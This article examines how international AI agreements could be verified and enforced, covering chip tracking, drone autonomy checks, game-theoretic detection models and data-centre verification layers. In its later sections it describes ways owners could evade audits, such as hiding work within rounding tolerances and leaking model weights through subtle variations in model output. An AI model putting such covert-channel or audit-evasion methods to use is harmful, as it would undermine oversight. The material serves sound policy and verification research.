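# Detecting and policing the use of AI, and whether international agreements on it can be enforced

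## What has to be detected, and what it takes to enforce an agreement

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments agree on who may build AI systems, who may hold them and how they may be used. Like older agreements on weapons, it works only if the parties can detect violations and violations have consequences. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because states thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. Violations of an AI agreement are unusually hard to detect because much of what matters happens inside computers, where a forbidden program and a permitted one can look the same from outside.

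### From chip to product

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised processors called AI chips, which supply computing work known as "compute". Chips are the easiest input to a model to see, because they are physical objects and very few firms can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make cutting-edge chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of those chips. An outsider who knows how many chips a country has can subtract those whose use the country has accounted for. The remainder limits how much the country could be doing in secret, unless it also makes chips that nobody knows about.

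Companies and governments install these chips in data centres. Satellite images can show roughly how big a data centre is, and other sources may roughly indicate what hardware is inside, but neither shows what the chips are computing. Almost any computation can run on any suitable hardware, and Harack and colleagues conclude that watching from a distance cannot by itself settle whether a state is obeying rules on AI development.

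Training produces a model by running large amounts of data through chips. Its size is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set number of them. A very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which an outsider may notice. But a developer can split the work between sites, as Google did when it trained one of its Gemini models across several data centres, so the size of one building may not reveal the size of the model. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that leaves much less for an outsider to notice. Making small changes to a freely downloadable model costs only thousands of dollars and requires only consumer hardware.

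Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Outsiders learn for certain that the file exists only when someone publishes it. Anyone can then download and run this open-weight model without the developer's permission or knowledge, and the copies they make are not public. If the file stays private, outsiders can observe little, and a holder who says they have made no copies has almost no way to prove it.

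Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. It may take place in the same data centres as training or, for smaller models, on a single machine. It is very difficult to tell reliably what kind of work a data centre's customers are doing, even with substantial data on how they use its hardware and even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Inference has become more important since developers began building "reasoning" models, which do more of their computing while they work on an answer. A rule that counts only the operations used in training therefore misses part of what makes such a model capable.

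The last stage is the product, such as a chatbot, a camera network or a drone. Outsiders can see the product and often its effects, but seldom its software. For example, two drones of the same make may differ only in whether a person or an AI model chooses the target.

### Building, holding and using

A rule on AI can apply at different points along this chain, and the evidence it requires depends on where it applies. For example, an agreement between governments to train no model above a compute threshold until it has passed certain safety tests would be a rule on building. Chips, electricity and data centre records are all relevant to whether a state has kept the agreement.

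A rule on holding would govern who may possess a model. States might agree that no private group may have a model able to produce chemical weapons, just as no private group may legally own a nuclear weapon. Checking such a rule means proving that a capability is absent. A state can demonstrate a capability it has, but to show that it lacks one it has to open much of its activity to scrutiny, and a doubter can still suspect a hidden copy.

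Rules on use govern what someone does with a model on a particular occasion. An example is a ban on letting AI select human targets without a person's approval. The model and the drone that carries it may both be legal, and the violation is a single act. The evidence is a log that the violator controls, or whatever other traces the act leaves.

Harack and colleagues emphasize the early stages, chips and the creation of models, because they expect rules there to be easier to verify and to stay useful however powerful AI becomes. But a rule on building models does nothing about those that already exist.

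### Promises, treaties and their policing

Governments can put any of these rules into a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty is legally binding, though usually not from the moment of signature. Many treaties need ratification, a country's formal consent after signing, and enter into force only when enough signatories have ratified them. The United States and Russia, for example, signed START II, which would have cut their nuclear missiles and bombers, but it never entered into force and Russia renounced it in 2002. A political commitment is a public promise by states or companies that is not legally binding, such as the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

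A treaty can be legally binding without including a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no verification protocol. Harack and colleagues give two reasons: the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, and effective checks would have required gathering information on the civilian biotechnology industry, perhaps including its trade secrets. Arms control scholars call the second difficulty the transparency-security trade-off, because a state that reveals enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets and become less secure. For chemical weapons, states instead delayed a convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades.

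*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the standard definitions of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is the collection of information, by instruments or inspectors. Verification is the whole process of gathering and analysing that information to judge whether a party is complying. Enforcement is the response if it is not, which the handbook defines narrowly as coercion under the authority of the UN Security Council. A wider sense suits AI better, covering anything other parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. For example, if a satellite photographs a large new building with its own power station, that is monitoring. If analysts conclude that the building is an undeclared data centre, that is verification. Cutting off the supply of chips to the state that built it would be enforcement.

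States can monitor each other without consent through satellites, intercepts and other intelligence, known as national technical means. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes how the United States and Russia have relied on these for most of what they know about each other's compliance. Since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges and on-site inspections. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access to data centres can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist. Intelligence can be hard to use for enforcement. A government that learns of a violation from a spy or a hacked network may keep quiet because presenting the evidence could expose the source.

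UNIDIR's handbook lists three purposes of verification, the first of which is to detect violations early enough for the other parties to respond. The United States has applied a similar standard to its own treaties, asking whether it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. Under that standard, a treaty could be verifiable even if trivial breaches went undetected.

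The second purpose of detection is to deter cheating, and it does not have to be perfect to do so. A government considering cheating cannot be sure that it will go unnoticed, or for how long, and each additional source of information adds to its uncertainty. But the risk of detection will not deter a party that does not mind being caught.

Verification also lets parties prove that they are complying, which removes a motive for others to cheat in self-defence. This third function is open to abuse, because a violator may submit to inspections in the hope that they will find nothing wrong. Krass, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in 1985, counted only deterrence and confidence as fundamental purposes, and held that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough. The parties have to settle that in each negotiation.

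### Why the speed of detection matters

Game theory makes the link between detection and compliance exact. In the prisoner's dilemma, two parties each choose in secret whether to comply or cheat. Each receives 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it receives 5 and the other receives less than 1. In a single round, each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and each receives 1 instead of 3.

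This can change if the parties play repeatedly and each complies until it notices that the other has cheated, then cheats in every later round. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a party values future payoffs, so a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ today. A patient government has a high δ. Harack and colleagues note that δ can also represent the probability that the two parties will deal with each other again.

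Now suppose that cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds. A party that complies for ever receives 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A cheat receives 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a cheat gains in each round before discovery, and the denominator is what the cheat loses on discovery. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same condition for firms that keep prices high without a formal cartel, where a firm that undercuts its rivals profits for a number of periods before they can react. The table shows the discount factor that compliance requires at various delays, and what cheating is worth to a party whose factor is 0.8. Complying is worth 15 to that party.

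| Rounds before cheating is noticed (k) | Discount factor needed | Value of cheating when δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 23.6 |

If the other side discovers cheating after one round, even a rather impatient party complies. If discovery takes four rounds, the party in the table does better by cheating, although its patience and all the payoffs are the same. Slow detection thus breaks an agreement that fast detection would have sustained, and if nobody ever notices the cheating, no δ below 1 is high enough to prevent it. The relevant delay is the time until the other side can act on the information, so an exact record that arrives years late may be less useful than a rough one that arrives immediately.

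Punishment can make up for some of the delay in discovery. If sanctions cut the payoff after discovery from 1 to 0, the right-hand side of the condition falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and a party with a factor of 0.8 complies even when discovery takes four rounds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise distinguishes verification, which supplies information about the other party, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that the threat is believable only if carrying it out is in the punishers' own interest once the violation has happened. Sanctions usually do some harm to those who impose them.

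Two simplifications in the example make agreements look easier to sustain than they are. First, it assumes that nobody raises a false alarm. In a model by Ivaldi and colleagues, where firms could mistake an ordinary fall in demand for a rival's cheating, cooperation was harder to sustain, and it broke down once such falls happened more than half the time. Second, the example assumes that a cheat gains the same amount in every round and remains just as easy to punish. In AI, a few rounds of undetected cheating might bring a lasting lead. Innovation has a similar effect among firms, because a company that gets far enough ahead has less to gain from cooperation and less to fear from retaliation. If the prize were a decisive advantage over every other state, enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond even to small violations.

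### Four views on what follows

People who accept all of this still disagree about what international agreements on AI can achieve. Some think rules on AI use cannot be enforced because AI has low distinguishability, meaning that an outsider can rarely tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. Others think states can verify an agreement if it governs large data centres, since the most powerful models depend on large-scale computing, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Defenders of voluntary commitments think public promises are useful even when nobody verifies them. Still others think an agreement holds only where the other parties are able and willing to punish a violator.

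## The view that rules on AI use cannot be enforced

Sceptics argue that because AI is software inside ordinary goods, an outsider cannot tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. A state could resolve this by opening its systems to inspectors, but that would expose other secrets. Even passing an inspection would prove little, because an engineer can start or undo a violation by changing code. Sceptics conclude that no state can rely on another's promise, and that each will do what it fears the others are doing. The argument is strongest against rules on military use, where states keep the most secrets and lose the most if a rival cheats.

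### Permitted and forbidden uses look alike

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have agreed to limit many of them. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies on two scales to explain why some attempts at such limits succeed and others fail.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is low when the military and civilian versions of a technology look the same, are made in the same way, are deployed in similar patterns, and can be quickly converted from one to the other. For example, battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is low for nuclear technology, which has a few important uses at isolated sites, and high for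 aircraft.

When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, states need more information to catch a violation. Giving that information is more dangerous when the technology is widely integrated, because inspectors see more than they came to check. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones would also learn how much the country could produce in a war, and perhaps how the firm builds its power systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" for technologies with both properties, in which states reject almost any agreement because it would reveal either too little to catch violations or too much about everything else.

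Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies. They split the technologies that moved along the scales over time into separate periods, which gave 29 cases. The table shows the number of cases in which an agreement limited the technology in some way.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| High integration | 16 of 16 | 1 of 5 |

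Three of the seventeen agreements in the bottom row were terms that victors imposed on a defeated country. The five cases in the dead zone are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification. Before 2006, drones were easy to distinguish, and states had an agreement on them that they could monitor with their own intelligence. Commercial competition then made small drones cheap and common, and later proposals for limits failed.

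Anti-satellite weapons are perhaps the closest parallel to AI. American and Soviet negotiators tried to limit them in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that it would never serve as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Inspections might have helped, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". The same two governments signed agreements on missiles in 1979 and 1987, so hostility alone does not explain why the anti-satellite talks failed.

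Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. The features that distinguish a military system will probably lie deep in its source code, and states will refuse to show the code because it could reveal how their other weapons and products work. Vaynman and Volpe call the challenges to controlling AI "insurmountable".

The historical record supports that forecast less strongly than the table suggests. There are only five cases, and one of them could easily have been classified differently. Chemical and biological technology since the 1950s are both rated as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to distinguish. But Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone and leave chemical technology, which has a treaty with intrusive inspections, outside it. If both belonged there, the dead zone would contain six cases and two agreements,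 one of them verified by inspectors. The 24 technologies also do not include AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, as electricity does, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. Much military AI is of this kind, but states may have a good deal to gain from limiting it.

Military uses of a technology can also become easier to distinguish from civilian ones. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into underground silos, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Military AI so far has no comparable feature that sets it apart from civilian AI.

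### What inspectors learn besides compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating, the obvious explanation for arms races, cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by letting others inspect it. With enough access, inspectors would detect cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other. Yet states spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, largely free of any agreed limit. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections that reveal whether a state is complying can also expose its military weaknesses. Their model shows when this trade-off rules out a deal.

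In the model, state B may secretly try to arm and state A may monitor it. B's attempt succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let S be the largest reward that A could offer B for complying, G what B gains by acquiring the weapons compared with being punished, k the cost of arming, and δ the discount factor. A deal can deter B from cheating when

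δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is what B can expect to gain by cheating. The left-hand side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because B succeeds and the new weapons become known or because A catches the attempt. The condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

The security requirement sets a maximum level of access for inspectors. If they learn too much about B's bases and weaknesses, A does better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. An agreement based on inspections is possible only if the minimum level of access is no higher than this maximum. If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But if every visit reveals a lot about B's military, there may be no level of access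 that satisfies both sides.

AI in weapons meets both requirements poorly. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when a capability is small, when a state can deploy it quickly and at many sites, and when it resembles something permitted. All of this is true of software. Inspections are also riskier when other secrets sit close to what is being inspected, and the AI in a weapon sits next to its sensors, its communications and the tactics of the unit using it. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone knows immediately when B has armed. A state that has changed the software in its drones may reveal nothing until it uses them, and perhaps not even then, so the real problem is harder than the one they model.

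Iraq is their example of how badly this can end. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. It had still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden its earlier programmes, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. A government's refusal to show inspectors the code of its weapons would be just as hard to interpret.

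States have sometimes made inspections safer by restricting them. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go, and inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended after a set period. A brief look was often enough because tanks and missiles are easy to recognise, but it would not show what a drone's software allows the drone to do.

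### A drone with two settings

Suppose an army has a drone with a camera, a processor that can recognise vehicles and people, and a link to an operator. The drone can be set either to propose a target and wait for the operator to approve the strike, or to strike without approval. A treaty requires human approval for every strike, and an inspector wants to know whether the army is complying.

The army has a practical reason to cheat, because a drone that needs no approval can keep operating when its radio link fails. Electronic warfare can cut that link, and Harack and colleagues note that it substantially affects the range and usefulness of remotely piloted weapons, though some drones avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable.

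The inspector could open the airframe to learn how much computing power, memory and electricity the drone has. Harack and colleagues consider it technically possible to show this way that a device is incapable of full autonomy. That does not help here, because the drone needs much the same processor to propose a target as to attack one. The inspector could instead look for wiring that prevents the AI from firing without an outside signal, which would distinguish a legal drone from an illegal one. But the army would have to reveal the design in detail and allow some form of check on every drone of that type, and an enemy can use almost any detail of a weapon's design to devise countermeasures. The signal might also come from another computer instead of a person.

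The code would show whether the drone can strike without approval, but only in the version inspected. The owner can modify the device afterwards, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. A ban on updates would solve it, but few armies would accept one because they update software often. Another possibility is a chip that reports a fingerprint of the drone's software, a short string of characters that changes whenever the software does. Inspectors could then repeat the check without seeing the software itself. Harack and colleagues know of no such mechanism for weapons and think building one might take several years of focused effort, if it is feasible at all. In this example, the fingerprint would have to cover the approval setting as well as the AI model, since the same model may run with either setting.

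Logs are more directly relevant because they can record whether anyone approved a particular strike. But the army that owns the drone also keeps its logs and could alter them. Even an accurate entry shows only that an approval arrived, not that a person looked at the image first.

A drone's behaviour on the battlefield reveals even less about whether an operator or the software chose the target, since the explosion is the same either way. If a drone with no cable keeps following a moving vehicle after jamming has cut its radio link, it is probably steering itself, but the operator may have approved that vehicle as a target before the link failed.

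Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on AI-enabled weapons can be verified only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on computing in data centres to go from unverifiable to verifiable over the same period. The difference is partly technical, because a weapon moves around and its owner can alter it anywhere. It is also political, because the checks on weapons that already look technically possible would reveal more than armies are likely to accept. Most of the checks that would reveal less depend on hardware that nobody has built yet.

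These grades are expert judgements. Harack and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They chose weapons because secrecy matters more for them than for any other AI device, and they focused on technical checks that could work at scale, giving less attention to checks that rely on personnel and institutions. Rules for civilian drones should be easier to verify.

### Evidence after the event

An army that will not show its logs during a war may be willing to show them afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a scheme for this in 2013, and Harack and colleagues think it would need no speculative technology. When a drone strikes, it stores a full record and produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the record. The army gives the string to the other parties, who can learn nothing about the strike from it. An altered record would no longer match its string, so after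 the war a neutral body can examine the records and confirm that the army has not changed them. The army can hand over the strings in daily or weekly bundles so that nobody can use them to count its drones.

This answers part of the objection that code is easy to change. The army can still switch the setting, but it cannot switch it back and then rewrite the record of what the drone did in between. The commitment does not prove that the original record was true, and full records from a drone that operates for months might need more storage than it can carry. Someone also has to judge whether the records show compliance. Ideally a program would do this in a facility where no foreign official could read the records, but the laws of war are very difficult to turn into a program. Human judges would inevitably learn things about the army's operations that have nothing to do with compliance.

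Investigators can compare the logs with other evidence, such as wreckage, which may show what processor a drone carried and how its makers wired the trigger. If they know that a strike took place and the army has no record of it, they can ask the army to explain why. Harack and colleagues add that captured devices, intelligence and whistleblowers might reveal a forbidden change to the hardware. Whistleblowers could also expose changes to software. One engineer may be able to change one drone in minutes, but an army that wants to rely on autonomous strikes has to write orders and train crews, so many people will know about it.

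All of this evidence comes late. In the repeated game described earlier, slow detection can make cheating worthwhile even for a patient government. A state that expects to win the war by cheating may also not worry about an inquiry years later. Harack and colleagues think that checks after several years could still deter some misuse and strengthen legal norms, but they are unsure whether states would accept disclosure even after a delay, or trust a rival that insisted on the delay.

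Where a technology falls in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities, and to look at the effects of what others do instead of what they develop or possess. For instance, a rule against attacking ambulances applies whether a person or a program chose the target, and nobody has to read any code to establish that an ambulance was hit. But other states can respond only after the damage is done. Vaynman and Volpe think this may be tolerable, which seems reasonable for a single unlawful strike but much less so for an attack that could decide a war.

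A rule on effects also cannot protect human approval for its own sake. If the drone in the example attacks only enemy tanks, it breaks no such rule, even if nobody approved any of the strikes. Rules on effects would therefore do much to satisfy people who object to autonomous weapons because the weapons make mistakes, but very little for people who object to machines deciding whom to kill. The sceptics' argument still stands for that second objection.

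### Promises that nobody can check

Finally, the sceptics argue that states will not bind themselves if they cannot check on each other. Many critics of arms control in general agree, arguing that a hostile government will not give up a weapon it considers essential, and that governments which have invested in a treaty are slow to call out violations because they want to save it.

States have nevertheless agreed to bans that were hard to verify. Besides the Biological Weapons Convention, one example is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which covered chemical and biological weapons when states could not easily tell military from peaceful work on them. Vaynman and Volpe point out that it restricted only the use of these weapons in battle, which was the most observable part. This makes it an early example of a rule on behaviour. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing strategic weapons in orbit without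 any provisions for verifying the ban, although American officials believed their own intelligence could detect a violation.

Agreements also do not require friendly relations. Egel and Vaynman, writing in *War on the Rocks* in 2021, found that arms control is possible even when geopolitics are tense, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary. These examples refute the claim that states never make agreements they cannot fully verify, but they do not show that states keep such agreements.

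Governments are now considering such a promise about autonomous weapons, which UN guidance defines as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. They have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. In October 2026 seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer then proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

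The parties' review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Its Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, regretted the outcome. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

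The result fits the sceptics' prediction, but the reasons given were different. The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. As JURIST describes it, the main dispute was whether those laws are adequate, and most participating governments thought they were not designed for automated targeting. Better verification would not by itself settle that dispute. It might matter more later, because a government that does not want limits has little reason to argue about how to check them.

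For now, international discussion is moving towards softer measures that states adopt publicly and apply themselves. Harack and colleagues observe that each state generally sets up its own system to follow its own interpretation of the rules on AI-enabled weapons, and that other states can see very little of how that system works.

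## The view that rules on large data centres can be verified

People who believe states can verify agreements on AI mostly accept the sceptics' case about weapons. They would apply the rules earlier, in the large data centres where developers train the most capable models and run them for the public. A data centre stays in one place, and inspectors can attach equipment to it. Several groups have worked out what that equipment would have to do, and in 2026 researchers tested parts of it. Most results so far come from single chips and simulations.

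### Why chips

Developers need compute, data and algorithms to build an AI model. Compute depends on chips, which are physical and come from few makers, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and carry out of a building unnoticed. Harack and colleagues consider compute the easiest of the three to control in a way that others can verify. They expect it to stay central even if the relative costs of the three change, because nobody can develop or run AI without hardware, and specialised chips greatly outperform the alternatives.

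The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart developed their designs, recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, since many data centres train no AI and the supply of chips is easier to secure. The simplest method in MIRI's *Summary* of those designs is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. States could start almost immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in. Chips could also report their location by exchanging signals with several servers, because the delay shows roughly how far away each server is. But a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the location. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes a way to recognise GPUs, the most common AI chips, without relying on such keys. The method was up to 100% accurate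 in small tests, but its security is not yet established.

### What there is to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Suppose states agree that no developer may release a new model widely until the model has passed a test of how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The developer declares which model it trained, how it trained it and what the test found. The verifier has to confirm that the declared training produced this model and that the model has the properties the agreement requires.

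The verifier must also account for all of the data centre's capacity to make sure that it did nothing else. Secret data centres are a separate problem, because verifiers cannot install meters in buildings they do not know about.

Verifying compliance with most rules on AI models involves the same technical task of identifying the model, data and code that a developer used so that others can test them. States could therefore start building the equipment for this before they agree on the rules. The EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on themselves, but self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

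### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

One layer of verification is inside the chip. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only approved software, and Confidential Computing, which shields data from the machine's owner while the chip processes it. Chips with stronger versions of these features could log their activity for confidential analysis. This layer could reveal the most about what a chip did, but it also needs the most new engineering. Researchers have to find a way to tell from the log what a program did, even if someone wrote the program to mislead them. They also need a way to compare a finished chip with its published design, to be sure the manufacturer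 added nothing. Chipmakers would then have to adopt the new features, and states might have to replace insecure chips they already own.

A second layer uses network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that it can be compared with the declared work. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so a hidden training run would be hard to keep off the network. States could add some kinds of tap to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from this traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared job. Both sides would also need small computing clusters that they trust to analyse what the taps collect.

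Analog sensors, the third layer, measure physical quantities such as the electricity a chip draws. They cannot show what the chip is computing, so Baker and colleagues combine them with re-running, in which auditors repeat some of the declared jobs to check whether the owner described them truthfully. The sensors help establish whether the declared jobs account for all the computing that took place. This layer still lacks suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and good estimates of how much power a given job should use.

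The other three layers, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes would let employees report violations privately and within a narrow scope, so that they need not expose unrelated secrets. Interviews might reveal inconsistencies in a false story. All three layers have precedents, and states could use them with little preparation, but it is harder to predict how well they would work. A whistleblower programme can fail if the violators are few and loyal, and an interview can fail if the violators lie well. Intelligence findings are hard for third parties to check.

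Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, including the ways of cheating they considered. They also warn that cheats could probably get round the three technical layers until research advances substantially. For now, a state that signed such an agreement would rely mainly on people to detect cheating.

### Re-running declared work

Auditors can test a declaration by repeating a small, random part of the work. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay about proposals by the MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, explains how this could work between rivals. When an answer leaves the data centre, the verifier's computer calculates its hash, a short fingerprint like those in the scheme for recording drone strikes. The hash goes to the verifier's headquarters, and the data centre's owner can check that nothing else leaves with it.

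Later the verifier chooses some of the hashes, at random or because something looks odd. For each one, the owner sends everything needed to repeat the work, including the original question and the model weights, to a sealed room inside the data centre, where computers repeat the calculation. If the new answer has the same hash as the old one, the owner described the work truthfully. The auditors' computer can also check whether the agreement allowed the work, and only a signed verdict leaves the room.

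If a share p of the records are false, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreports one record in a thousand. If n checks find nothing wrong, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of the records are false, so 300 clean checks put the limit at 1%. These figures don't depend on the size of the data centre, so auditors need to repeat only a tiny part of the work even in a very large one.

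The method assumes that repeating a calculation gives the same result, but on AI chips it often does not. A chip adds many numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. An auditor who repeats a computation may therefore get a different result even when the owner has reported it honestly, as Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hawkeye*. Auditors could accept approximate matches, but an owner might then hide extra work or secret messages within the differences they allow.

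Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of these differences are predictable. Cankaya ran ordinary inference software repeatedly with the same type of chip, software, number format and number of requests processed together. The results were identical in every bit, except with certain software for compressed models. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model is running, so an owner would have to log only one extra number at each step.

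Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts exactly what several generations of NVIDIA chips will produce, and tested it on a complete pass through a small language model. Auditors may therefore not need the same chips as the owner. The rounding errors are also useful evidence, because they show which hardware and software the owner used.

Training is harder to repeat than inference. An answer has a clear beginning and end, but training runs for long stretches between saved checkpoints while all the chips exchange results, so repeating one stretch could occupy the entire data centre. In some newer methods, groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally. The essay's author speculates that if developers adopted these methods, auditors could repeat a single group's share of the work.

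Random checks are also limited to work that left a record. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want to make it hard to get the results of an undeclared job out of the building. All traffic would pass through a gateway that hashes the content, overwrites the parts of each message where someone could hide information, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no signal. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not built one.

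They also calculate that data could still leak through slight variations in a model's answers, which might carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token, the small unit of text in which a model writes. At a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, this would add up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running would prevent most of this leakage because auditors would no longer have to tolerate small variations. The gateway cannot stop forbidden work whose results stay inside, and it is useless if the owner has another way to send data out, such as a hidden radio.

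### Accounting for the chips' time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for undeclared nuclear activity by comparing a plant's list of all its nuclear material with what inspectors find, to see whether any is missing. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considered 24 of the agency's tools and proposed similar inventories of data centre hardware. Krawec rated the inventories' feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

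Compute accounting applies the same idea to the chips' time. The verifier estimates how much computing a data centre could have done, then subtracts what the declared jobs needed. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the month's total is

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the declared jobs account for 92% of this, about 8 × 10²³ FLOP is unaccounted for. Some chips may have been idle, some jobs may have failed, or the estimate may be wrong. But a hidden job could also have used 800 of the chips all month.

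This gap would hardly matter under a rule on very large training runs. A US executive order of 2023 temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a cheat using 8 × 10²³ a month would need about ten years to reach that threshold. But with a million chips, the same 8% would reach it in about five weeks. A limit on unexplained computing should therefore be a total in FLOP across all of a state's data centres, not a percentage at each. The gap would also matter more if the agreement covered fine-tuning or running forbidden models, which need far less compute, and it will matter more as developers learn to train capable models with less.

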